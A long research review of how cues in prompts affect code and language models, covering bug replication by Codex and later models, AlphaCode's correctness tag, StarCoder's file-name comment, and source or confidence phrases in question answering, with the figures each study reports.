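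Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested Codex and similar models on 16,899 Java bugs that programmers had each fixed by changing one statement. The models wrote the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix, though most completions matched neither. The bugs that Codex reproduced had also tended to take programmers longer to fix. This makes sense if Codex was reproducing them from memorized training data, because a long-lived bug leaves more copies there. But such bugs may also survive because they resemble correct code, which would make them harder for programmers to notice and more likely for a model to write.

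Jesse and colleagues also added machine-written comments to the code above the bug. This shifted Codex towards the fixes, even when the comments were generated from the buggy version of the code. Perhaps the comments acted as a sign of quality, because commented code resembles careful code. They could also have helped by interrupting a passage that the model had memorised.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran the test on newer models. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. The seven models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-7B, StarCoder2-15B and a small CodeGen. Each model received the file up to the line before the bug and generated the next line. Without running that line, Guo and colleagues compared its text with the bug and the fix, and counted it as buggy or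 correct depending on which it resembled more. They put lines that resembled neither in a separate category. They also tested the models on 546 lines of ordinary code with similar structure, mostly from the same files.

GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 12.27% of the bug-prone places and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. Counting near matches raises these figures to 31.9% and 61.0%, but that comparison is less fair because a near match in ordinary code has no historical bug to resemble, so it can only count as correct. Across the seven models, correct and buggy lines were about equally common in the bug-prone places.

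Many of the buggy lines repeated the historical bug character for character, including 15% of Gemma-7B's and 82.61% of GPT-4o's. The paper gives an average of 44.44%, but the counts in its main results add up to 415 exact repeats among 1,043 buggy lines, or 39.8%.

GPT-4o's results are good evidence that it had memorised many of these bugs along with their fixes. It wrote either the exact bug or the exact fix in 55.5% of the bug-prone places, but the exact line in only 33.5% of the ordinary ones. Without memorisation, it would be odd for bug-prone lines to be so much easier to predict. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data. Exact repeats fell to about 21% of its buggy lines. Gemma-7B's share rose slightly on the newer bugs, from 15% to 19%, so the change of dataset alone probably doesn't explain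 GPT-4o's fall.

The study doesn't test whether a model writes more bugs when the surrounding code is faulty, since the models saw only the code above each bug, which was ordinary code from released projects. It does show that models still recall old bugs after later training. GPT-4o is instruction-tuned, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote 65 exact bugs and 76 exact fixes in the same 546 places.

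### Signs of a careless author

There is less evidence outside the Codex experiment that models infer a careless author. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, 2021), a security study of Copilot, provides some. One task was to write a database query, where a common mistake lets an attacker insert commands. Copilot produced 4 vulnerable programs out of 25 when the file's author line named the lead developer of urllib3, a widely used Python library, and 11 out of 24 when the line named the study's lead author.

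An author's name contains no bug to copy, so the difference suggests that the model infers something about who wrote the file. But the study covered 17 variants of this prompt with about 25 programs each, so some large differences would appear by chance.

### Instruction-tuned models and coding agents

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in AI-written code, includes the closest thing to a modern version of the Codex test. The researchers took 200 real functions with security flaws and had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, write code from either the flawed or the repaired version. Flaws were 1.0 to 5.5% more common after the flawed version, but the increase was not statistically significant. The result was similar when the researchers instructed the models to imitate the pattern exactly. Repaired examples gave no protection, and about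 45% of the output was vulnerable with either version.

A small effect could still exist, though a large one should have been visible. Across the six models, 287 flaws appeared only after the flawed version and about 187 only after the repaired one. Wu and colleagues used a statistical test that does not account for this pairing, and with 200 functions per group it could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points. They also relied on a prompt to detect the flaws, but elsewhere in the same paper language models were only moderately good at recognising vulnerable functions, and detection errors tend to hide real differences. The models were also given only one flawed function, while Codex was given three.

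Unlike a model that completes one file, a coding agent searches a repository, edits several files, runs tests and revises its work. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested whether messy code harms that work. They made a clean and a messy version of each of six repositories. The two versions behaved the same but differed in things like duplicated logic, dead code and overlong functions. Some of the messy versions were meant to look like the work of a team without code review, which ought to suggest careless authors. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version.

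On average, the agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean repositories and 92.1% in the messy ones, so the mess did not make its finished work less correct. But it worked more efficiently in clean code, using 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returning to files it had already edited 34% less often. The extra returns in messy code could mean that it made more mistakes there and then corrected them, which the pass rates would not show. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality, so a lower pass rate in messy code would have suited their employer better. They didn't vary whether the code had bugs or measure how clean the agent's own code was.

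*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents that repeatedly extend their own earlier code as the requirements change. The structure of the code got worse over time in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of human-run repositories. The agents may be imitating their own poor code, but they could equally be writing poor code at every step regardless of what came before. Giving an agent clean code halfway through a run would help distinguish between these explanations.

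Recent models still copy faults that look right. In *Coding in a Bubble?*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to adapt code for a new program in which part of that code was wrong. In one example, the code combined two status values with a plus sign, but the new program stored each status as a separate binary digit and needed the operator "or". GPT-4o kept the plus sign and gave it a probability of practically 100%. It chose correctly when the researchers left the operator blank or put in a minus sign, which was plainly wrong. Copying a plausible pattern explains this well, but inferring a careless author can't easily explain it, because the minus sign is the more careless mistake and did no harm. Over the whole benchmark, such faults lowered the models' performance by up to 30%, and the models often overlooked a fault and repeated it. Part of this may come from the task, since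 adapting existing code usually means keeping most of it.

Later models therefore seem less prone to the problem OpenAI found in Codex, where bad code led to new and unrelated mistakes. They still repeat plausible faults in code they are asked to reuse, and they still recall old bugs. Instruction tuning may not be the reason for the improvement, because the newer models are also larger, had different training data and, in the case of agents, can test their own work. None of these studies tested this directly by giving a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same buggy functions followed by the same new task.

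## Telling a code model that the solution is correct

In 2022 DeepMind tried something close to the quality label that OpenAI's researchers had suggested for Codex. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a system for programming contests whose training data marked each solution as correct or incorrect. A year later, the developers of the StarCoder model used a comment in its prompt to label the coming solution as correct, although they hadn't trained the model on correctness labels. Both groups reported better scores, but part of each improvement may have had another cause.

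### AlphaCode's header

Competitors on Codeforces submit complete programs to solve problems, and the site runs them on hidden tests. It reports whether each program passed them all, so DeepMind could label code as correct or incorrect without paying anyone to judge it. Its dataset, CodeContests, has 13,328 training problems from Codeforces and two older collections, with an average of about 920 submitted programs each. About 36% of those programs are correct. DeepMind had discarded Python and C++ programs that passed less than a tenth of the tests, so the remaining incorrect ones at least partly worked.

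AlphaCode learned first from 715 GB of GitHub code and then from the contest data. In the second stage, a header above each problem description gave some facts about the problem and the solution. One header reads:

```
RATING: 1200
TAGS: dp,implementation
LANGUAGE IS python3
CORRECT SOLUTION
```

The rating gives the problem's difficulty on a scale from 800 to 3,500, and the tags name techniques that might help, such as dynamic programming ("dp"). The last line is the quality label, which was INCORRECT SOLUTION if the program had failed. When AlphaCode attempted a new problem, DeepMind always supplied CORRECT SOLUTION. This is a clean example of conditional training, because the model had seen that exact label many times and the labels were based on running the code.

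AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem, and DeepMind scored it in two ways. Pass@k, also used in the Codex paper, is the share of problems for which at least one of k programs passes the hidden tests. 10@k allows only ten submissions per problem. To choose them, the system discards every program that fails the few example tests printed in the problem, which removes about 99% of them, and picks ten of the rest. Wrong programs that pass the examples can take up those ten submissions, so 10@k can be low even when pass@k is high.

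### What the correctness tag added

DeepMind added improvements one at a time to a version of AlphaCode with about a billion parameters. The table gives 10@k on 117 unseen problems before and after the step that introduced the correctness tag.

| Programs written per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

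With a thousand programs per problem, the solve rate rose by more than half. With a hundred thousand or more, it rose by less than one percentage point, and the confidence intervals overlap. This makes sense if the tag mainly increases the share of good programs, because a system that writes a hundred thousand programs will often find a good one anyway. Someone who asks for a single program is closer to the thousand-program case, though the paper doesn't report the tag's effect on single attempts.

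We can't attribute the whole gain to the tag, because the same step added a second training task. A small extra network was trained to predict from AlphaCode's internal activity whether the program was correct. DeepMind didn't use these predictions when generating programs, but this training alone could have improved the model. Li and colleagues also point out that the labels let DeepMind train on wrong submissions that might otherwise mislead the model. If the earlier versions were trained only on correct programs, the later ones also benefited from more data.

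### The wrong tag and no tag

DeepMind isolated the tag's effect better in a further test, which took models already trained on the labels and changed only the last line of the header. Asking for an INCORRECT SOLUTION lowered 10@k but not pass@k. Leaving the line out lowered both, though not significantly.

Tagging the solution as incorrect can lower the chance that ten picked programs include a correct one without lowering pass@10,000. As an invented example, suppose that AlphaCode writes 10,000 programs for a problem and 10 of them are correct, whichever tag it is given. If 50 programs pass the example tests with the "correct" tag, ten random picks from those 50 include a correct program about 92% of the time. If 200 pass with the "incorrect" tag, the chance falls to about 41%. The problem counts as solved under pass@10,000 in both cases.

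Li and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the tag for incorrect solutions may produce more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones. Incorrect contest entries probably behave the same way, since competitors usually try the examples before submitting. AlphaCode seems to have learned something from the tag about the difference between a correct program and a nearly correct one. This is good evidence that a label can affect correctness as well as appearance, because both kinds of program look professional enough and give the right output on the examples.

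However, the effect was far from complete, and AlphaCode still solved some problems when given the INCORRECT tag. Correct and incorrect submissions for the same problem have a lot in common, such as how they read the input and often which algorithm they use, so a model that imitates nearly correct submissions will sometimes write a program that works.

The result without a tag is harder to explain. By the mixture formula, a model given no label should perform between the two labels, and closer to the "incorrect" one because 64% of the dataset is incorrect. On 10@k the drop was too small to be significant. On pass@k, leaving out the tag appeared to do slightly more harm than asking for a wrong answer, which the formula doesn't predict. This could be noise, or a header without its last line may have been unfamiliar to a model that had learned from headers with one. Either way, the test gives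 better evidence that a bad label does harm than that a good one helps.

### Topic tags and difficulty ratings

The rest of AlphaCode's header describes the problem rather than the quality of the solution. Codeforces publishes ratings and topic tags only after a contest, so DeepMind filled them in at random, with new values for each program.

The tags did affect what AlphaCode wrote. In one problem, the task is to find two numbers smaller than a given prime P that leave the same remainder when they divide P. With the tag "brute force", AlphaCode tended to write loops that search for a pair. With "number theory", it more often used the shortcut that 2 and P − 1 always work. It solved the problem 29 times with "number theory" and 9 times with "brute force".

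The true tags worked no better than random ones. With about a thousand programs per problem, the billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for each program, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% when DeepMind chose random tags once for each problem and kept them for every program. So the tags helped mainly by making the programs more varied, which is useful to a system that can test thousands of them but would be much less useful to someone who wants one good answer. In the step-by-step comparison, adding tags and ratings lowered the solve rate from 7.7% to 6.8% with a thousand programs and raised it by about half a percentage point with a hundred thousand or more.

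Claiming that a problem was easy generally worked better than claiming it was hard, probably because accepted solutions to easy problems are short and simple, and a model makes fewer mistakes in short programs. A high rating did relatively better on the harder problems. Li and colleagues worried that low ratings might lead to slow algorithms, which their tests were bad at catching. When they checked 50 accepted programs by hand, only 4% gave wrong answers, but 46% were wrong or too slow for a real contest. Part of the advantage of an "easy" label could therefore come from programs that Codeforces would have rejected.

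### StarCoder's file name and comment

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes two base models with 15.5 billion parameters each. (Its first author, Raymond Li, is not the Yujia Li who is first author of AlphaCode.) BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, trained StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens, mostly code in more than 80 programming languages. It then trained that model on a further 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder.

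BigCode's researchers looked through StarCoder's answers to HumanEval and noticed that some were effectively empty. The model had written `pass`, a Python command that does nothing, or a comment telling the reader to insert code. The researchers tried a few openings that they could put before every problem. The best one gave the file name `solutions/solution_1.py`, introduced by the special marker that had preceded file names in training, and then this comment:

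```
# Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise
```

The file name is a source cue and the comment is a quality label. The researchers gave the same opening to StarCoderBase, and the comment alone to CodeGen-16B-Mono, which has no marker for file names. The pass rates on HumanEval were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the opening |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 40.8% |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4% | almost unchanged |
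| CodeGen-16B-Mono (comment only) | 29.3% | 28.1% |

StarCoder's gain equals about 12 of the 164 problems. It is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the opening by its score on the same benchmark. They also ran it at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary prompt, and a lower temperature can raise the pass rate by itself. CodeGen also ran at 0.1 with the comment, but its pass rate still fell. That loss equals only two problems, so it is weak evidence that the comment does harm, but better evidence that StarCoder's gain doesn't carry over to other models.

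### Better programs or fewer blanks?

The opening may have helped StarCoder mostly by getting it to attempt every problem, since an empty answer always fails. If about 18% of StarCoder's original answers were empty, and the opening replaced them all with attempts that passed as often as the rest, that alone would raise the pass rate from 33.6% to 40.8%. The paper mentions several empty answers but gives no count. In slides about the model, Li (2023) calls a comment reading "solution here" a common failure and presents the opening as the fix.

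Empty answers are a natural result of predicting documents. GitHub has many course repositories in which a teacher provides a function's name and description and leaves the body for students to write. A HumanEval problem closely resembles these exercises, so a blank is a plausible prediction. A file called `solution_1.py` in a folder called `solutions` is much less likely to be a blank worksheet. The comment also indicates both that an implementation comes next and that it is correct. Indicating that an implementation comes next could be enough to remove the blanks, even if the word "correct" has no effect. Rerunning the test without that word, or with "incorrect" in its place as in DeepMind's experiment, would show how much it matters, and so would counting the empty answers before and after.

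Filling in blanks still helps the user, who gets a working function where there was none. AlphaCode's improvement was different, because the right tag seems to have reduced the number of plausible programs with hidden faults.

### Why one model and not the others

Comparing CodeGen with StarCoder doesn't show why the comment failed with CodeGen, because the two models had different training data and CodeGen received no file name. A fair comparison would need StarCoder's score with the comment alone. The researchers add that a different opening might help CodeGen.

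StarCoderBase's score hardly changed, even though it had the same design as StarCoder, had seen file names in the same format and received the same opening. Having seen a cue in training is therefore not enough to make it work. The only difference between the two models is StarCoder's extra training, which took it through the Python files about twice more. Perhaps this made StarCoder more likely to treat a HumanEval problem as an exercise and leave it blank, in which case the opening fixed a fault that StarCoderBase had less often. Li and colleagues saw empty answers from every model they tested, but they don't compare how often each model gave them. Alternatively, the extra training may have made StarCoder better at predicting what a Python file with that name contains.

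BigCode's researchers concluded that openings of this kind are usually specific to one model. A gain reported for one base model is therefore weak evidence that the same words will help another, even a closely related one.

### What StarCoder saw in training

BigCode put up to three facts at the top of each training file: the repository's name, the file's name, and the repository's number of stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. BigCode grouped the star counts into five bands, from 0 to more than 1,000, so that the model wouldn't learn exact numbers. Each fact had a 20% chance of appearing, independently of the others, so about half of the files had no header and fewer than 1% had all three facts.

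The researchers hid the headers this often so that the model could also work without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a 2025 study with artificial languages, found that training with headers made it easier to learn how to continue a known kind of document (p(y|q,c) in the mixture formula) but harder to learn to recognise the kind from the text alone (p(q|c)), because the header usually identified it. The resulting models did better than models trained without headers when the prompt contained enough text to reveal the kind of document, and could do worse when it didn't. A HumanEval problem is short, so a code model that always had headers in training might do badly on it without one. AlphaCode's small losses without its tag could be a mild case of this.

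StarCoder had also learned the formats of other documents, including forum-style discussions of bugs and records of changes to code, so its developers could choose the task without giving instructions. For example, they presented a function as the old version in a change record, with the message "add type hints to function", and StarCoder wrote the new version with type hints. The paper gives samples of these uses but no success rates. Still, the samples show that a familiar document format can work well for getting a particular kind of text, as opposed to better text.

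Recent work on prompts for code has mostly moved to instruction-tuned models. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compares a basic system prompt (the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a user's request) with increasingly detailed ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, the detailed prompts multiplied the odds of a correct program by 2.17 to 5.38. Those prompts gave the model more information about what to do, while StarCoder's opening contained no advice about programming, so the two results don't show whether instructions or document cues work better.

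### Asking for code with many stars

StarCoder was trained with a marker for stars, so an obvious experiment is to start the prompt with that marker and the highest band. BigCode's opening used only the file name, and published results for a prompt with many stars are hard to find. There are some reasons to doubt that such a prompt would help much.

Stars measure a project's popularity, and every file in the project gets the same number, including its test data and abandoned experiments. They are also easy to fake, and anyone who buys enough stars can move a bad repository into a higher band. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues) links the trade in fake stars to spam and malware.

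BigCode's *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on the project's earlier and smaller models, had already found that training only on repositories with at least five stars made 1.1-billion-parameter models significantly worse at writing code from descriptions. This was a surprise because other developers had used stars as a sign of quality. The filter also removed a lot of other code the models could have learned from, so the result doesn't show that popular code is worse. Labelling files by their stars avoids that loss. Even so, BigCode dropped the stars from the headers of its next generation of models and kept the repository names and file paths.

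Asking for many stars might also steer the model toward the wrong kind of code. Projects with thousands of stars are often large libraries and tools, whose files look little like a short exercise with a worked answer. A file called `solutions/solution_1.py` probably comes from a student's or hobbyist's project with few or no stars. If so, a request for 1,000 stars would steer the model away from the kind of file suggested by the cue that raised StarCoder's score.

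## Naming a source in the question: "Wikipedia says" and the language of forum answers

AlphaCode and StarCoder learned their labels and file names from headers that developers had added to the training data. Developers don't have to add phrases like "Wikipedia says" and "I think it's", because these are common on the web and already appear many times in a base model's training data. Two studies tested whether adding such phrases to a question improves the answer. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) measured how often models answered correctly. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) mainly measured how much of the answer was quoted from Wikipedia.

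### Fifty ways to start an answer

Zhou and colleagues gave language models trivia questions and wrote the first few words of each answer. After "What is the capital of France?", for example, they might add "I think it's" and let the model continue. They used fifty openings, including a bare "It's" as a control. They classified 31 as weakening the claim ("Perhaps it's") and 18 as strengthening it ("Undoubtedly it's").

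They also marked 27 of the openings as evidential, meaning that the phrase indicates where the information came from. Sixteen of these name a source, such as Wikipedia, a textbook or the internet, but the others include "Rumor says" and "As far as I'm aware".

Three of the datasets supplied 200 questions each: TriviaQA (from trivia websites), Natural Questions (Google searches) and clues from the quiz show Jeopardy. The fourth, CountryQA, asked for 53 capital cities. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with one-word answers and counted a response as correct if the answer appeared in its first ten tokens. They worked mainly with davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, but also tested three smaller ones (ada, babbage and curie) and two instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4.

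### Confident openings did worse

Across the four datasets, davinci averaged 47% accuracy after hedged openings and 40% after confident ones. On TriviaQA, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The table gives each model's average accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Model | Confident | Hedged | Evidential | Not evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 9.1% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
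| babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| curie | 31.3% | 33.3% | 34.7% | 30.1% |
| davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% | 44.9% | 43.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 79.9% |

Confident openings did worse in every model except ada, which rarely answered correctly anyway. The gap was widest in davinci and narrower in the two instruction-tuned models. Evidential openings helped a little in every model. But when Zhou and colleagues looked only at openings that name a source, they found no consistent gain for davinci across the four datasets.

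Much of the harm came from openings with verbs like "know" and "realize", which take the truth of the answer for granted. On CountryQA, davinci scored only 14% after "We realize it's", but it named every capital correctly after many other openings, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low score. A likelier explanation is that on the web "We realize it's" often leads to a word like "frustrating" rather than a city name, so davinci was predicting a different kind of sentence. If so, part of the loss resembles StarCoder's empty functions. "Wikipedia confirms it's" also takes the answer for granted, but it scored 60.0% on TriviaQA, slightly more than "Wikipedia suggests it's" (59.5%) and "Wikipedia says it's" (57.5%).

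Zhou and colleagues also put percentages into some openings. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated confidence was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. They suspected that people rarely use "100%" literally, so they read 100 forum posts that contained it. In 22, the writer was expressing doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 claimed certainty. A base model trained on such posts would be unlikely to learn to associate "100%" with reliable answers.

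### The plain question was hard to beat

davinci scored 62.5% on TriviaQA with a plain format that had no opening, just "Q:", the question and "A:". Only one of the fifty openings, "Online says it's", did better, with 66%. The difference is seven questions out of 200, and this was the best of fifty attempts, so it could easily be luck. On Jeopardy, the plain format scored 45% and the best opening 39%. On CountryQA, the plain format scored 100%, so no opening could beat it.

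Some of this loss comes from putting any words before the answer. The bare "It's", which has no marker of confidence or source, scored 38% on Jeopardy and no more than 55% on TriviaQA. A name is very likely to follow "A:", whereas "it's" could also lead to a description. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues put fifty worked examples in the prompt to teach GPT-3 to add such phrases itself. It was right about 80% of the time when the phrase came after the answer ("Paris. I think."), about 63% when it came before, and 78% with no phrase. When the phrase came first, accuracy was higher with confident phrases than with hedges (67% to 59%), the reverse of the main result.

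A fairer test of a source name therefore compares it with "It's". On that comparison, "Wikipedia says it's" gained at least 2.5 percentage points on TriviaQA and at least 6.5 on Natural Questions, but lost 3.5 on Jeopardy. Source names did best on Natural Questions, where the seven openings that beat the plain question all mention Wikipedia or the internet. The answers in that dataset come from Wikipedia, so "Wikipedia says" named their actual source.

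The reliability of the source seems to have mattered less. On TriviaQA, "The internet says it's" scored one point more than "Wikipedia says it's", and even "Rumor says" came within five questions of it. The openings that mention "two recent studies" or "the latest research" sound more authoritative than any of these but seldom begin a trivia answer, and they didn't reach the top ten on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or Jeopardy.

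When Zhou and colleagues pooled all six models and four datasets, six openings did significantly better than the plain question. The six openings with the highest averages all name Wikipedia or the internet. Because the pool includes the two instruction-tuned models, this result doesn't show that naming a source works better than the plain question for a base model.

### How people write on question-and-answer sites

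To explain why confidence hurts, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took the text from the Pile, a public collection of training data. Hedges such as "I think" and "it could be" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Confident phrases were more common in questions, with 280 per million words compared with 104 in answers. People asking for help often write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people giving it write "I think this should work for you". Zhou and colleagues suggest that models reproduce this pattern, so a confident opening makes the text look less like an answer.

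The counts for hedges support this account quite well, but those for confident phrases support it less than they seem to. One phrase, "I know", makes up 245 of the 280 confident phrases per million words in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, the rate is about 35 in both. None of the fifty openings uses "I know" ("We know it's" is the closest). "It must be", which Zhou and colleagues counted as a confident phrase, is nearly twice as common in answers as in questions, and it was also the best of the fifty openings on Jeopardy.

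The prompt already contains "A:", so the model hardly needs more evidence that it is writing an answer. Under the mixture formula, a phrase should help only if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. The Stack Exchange counts don't measure that. Comparing the wording of highly voted and poorly rated answers would come closer.

Zhou and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.03) between an opening's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model, and the model's accuracy with that opening. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar phrases make the model less accurate. How common a phrase was in training is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will help, and the text that usually followed it matters more.

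### Imitating an expert forum answer

A good prompt for getting a base model to answer like a forum expert would reproduce the forum page, with a specific title, a clearly written question and an answer that starts the way good answers on that site start. Good forum answers rarely start with "As a leading authority, I'm certain that". The people who write them respond to the details of the question and often hedge, out of politeness or because the person asking has left something out. For a question about a capital city, a good answer may be just the city's name, which would help to explain why the plain format did so well.

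This advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Zhou and colleagues inserted single phrases and never built a whole forum page. A page could also include a vote count or a mark showing that the asker had accepted the answer. These are quality labels, but a base model can have learned what they mean only if its developers kept them when extracting the site's text.

The advice also isn't just to add hedges. In the test with fifty worked examples, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it chose to hedge and 83% when it didn't. The model's choice to hedge therefore carries some information about how likely its answer is to be correct, unlike a hedge that the user types into every prompt.

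The confident tone of chat assistants is also a poor guide to how experts write. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer multiple-choice questions with a statement of certainty. GPT-3 and Llama-2 base models produced more hedges than confident phrases, while the versions trained on human ratings produced more confident phrases than hedges. A model that predicts such ratings gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to confident ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. Among nine instruction-tuned models, 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

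### Measuring quotation from Wikipedia

Weller and colleagues borrowed their idea from journalists, who attribute claims with "according to". They added an instruction to each question, such as "Answer according to Wikipedia", in the hope that the model would repeat more of what it had memorised from that source and make up less. To measure the effect, they introduced the QUIP score (short for "quoted information precision"). For an output Y and a corpus C, it is

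QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character sequences in Y that also occur in C) / (all 25-character sequences in Y)

Twenty-five characters is about five words. The score counts only exact matches, so a faithful paraphrase gets no credit. Wikipedia articles scored 99.9% against Wikipedia, and random documents from the Pile averaged 17%.

A high score doesn't mean that a text is true. Suppose a model copies a 500-character paragraph from Wikipedia but gets one digit of a date wrong. The paragraph contains 476 sequences of 25 characters, and the wrong digit spoils 25 of them, so the score is still about 95%. A model can also quote accurately about the wrong subject. In an example from Weller and colleagues, an instruction-tuned GPT-J had to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires." With the Wikipedia prompt, it answered "Only you can remember" and explained how memory works. This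 explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia than the one it wrote without the prompt, but both answers were wrong.

Outputs that quoted more were also more accurate on average. Weller and colleagues checked 50 outputs in each of four ranges of quotation score and found made-up content in about 20% of those scoring below 50%, but in only 6% of those scoring above 75%. This doesn't show that quoting made the answers more accurate, because the models also quoted more when the people and things in the question often appeared together with the answer in training text. A model has probably learned more about such subjects, which would raise both quotation and accuracy.

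### More quotation, but not always more correct answers

The wording that increased quotation most told the model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. It raised the QUIP score by a relative 5% to 105%, depending on the model and dataset. The largest increase was for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, which went from 14.9 to 30.6 on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its starting score was very low, below the average for random documents from the Pile.

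Weller and colleagues compared many wordings on ChatGPT. The table shows some of them, with the QUIP score on Natural Questions and the percentage of correct answers on two datasets.

| Added to the question | QUIP, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia" | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
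| Confident "expert editor for Wikipedia" | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
| Results found on Wikipedia, "Here's a direct quote" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| Information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |

The wording that produced the most quotation didn't produce the highest accuracy. Promising a direct quote increased quotation but lowered accuracy by more than five points on both datasets. The "expert editor" phrase also lowered accuracy. It combines a source, a persona and a declaration of confidence, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, though it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' findings on confident wording.

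ChatGPT gave its short answer first and its explanation afterwards, and the QUIP score covered only the explanation. Any quotation in the explanation therefore came too late to improve the answer. With the smaller models, Weller and colleagues asked for the answer in a separate step and added the Wikipedia phrase only when asking for the explanation, so accuracy on the short-answer datasets couldn't change. The best evidence that the phrase can help comes from text-davinci-003, whose accuracy rose from 68.2% to 71.8% on TriviaQA and from 24.3% to 29.3% on Natural Questions. Accuracy gains on specialised subjects were smaller. Referring ChatGPT to the US tax code raised its overlap with the code from 4.4 to 13.3 and its accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%.

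The Reddit prompt comes closest in the study to testing forum framing. Weller and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions with reference answers written by Reddit users. Asking for information from Reddit made ChatGPT's answers slightly less similar to the references, scoring 22.2 instead of 22.7 on a measure of overlapping text. Naming the forum evidently didn't make ChatGPT write more like its users.

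### Prompting a model to quote and training it to quote

Most of the models that Weller and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned. One exception was a version of Google's T5 that had been trained further to predict text but not to follow instructions. The Wikipedia phrase hardly changed this model's QUIP score, but it roughly doubled the score of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5 of the same size.

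This comparison is somewhat unfair to source cues. "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia" is a command, and such commands rarely appear above encyclopedia articles. A better test would give both models the same question twice, once with the command and once as an unfinished encyclopedia entry.

Even on instruction-tuned models, the phrase can have very little effect. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried it on Llama-2-7B-chat with questions from Natural Questions that need long answers. The QUIP score rose only from 34.9 to 36.2, and the answers got longer. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the most quotation raised the score to 50.4. Training the model to prefer those of its own answers that quoted more raised it to 54.5, with no special phrase in the prompt.

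The training also improved some answers. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model gave LeBron James, with four. The trained model gave the correct answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, in words mostly taken from Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four general tests each fell by less than two points.

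Zhang and colleagues also tested the base model, Llama-2-7B. It wasn't instruction-tuned, so they prompted it with the first 32 tokens of Wikipedia passages instead of the "according to" phrase. Its continuations scored 25.7 for overlap with Wikipedia, and the same kind of training raised this to 59.2. Although a real Wikipedia opening is about as clear a source cue as a prompt can contain, the score before this training was less than half the score after it.

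### Source names in recent models

There is still little evidence on base models. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested some but dropped them from its main experiments because they wrote far fewer hedges and confident phrases than instruction-tuned models. Most recent studies also address a different question, because they put a complete claim in the prompt and credit it to a source, whereas "Wikipedia says it's" leaves the claim for the model to fill in.

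In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 instruction-tuned models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing, each from an invented source. The models tended to favour facts from government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Because everything was fictional, the models can't have recalled the answers or the reputation of a particular newspaper, so they must have learned something general about kinds of source. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Giving an individual an academic title made only a slight difference.

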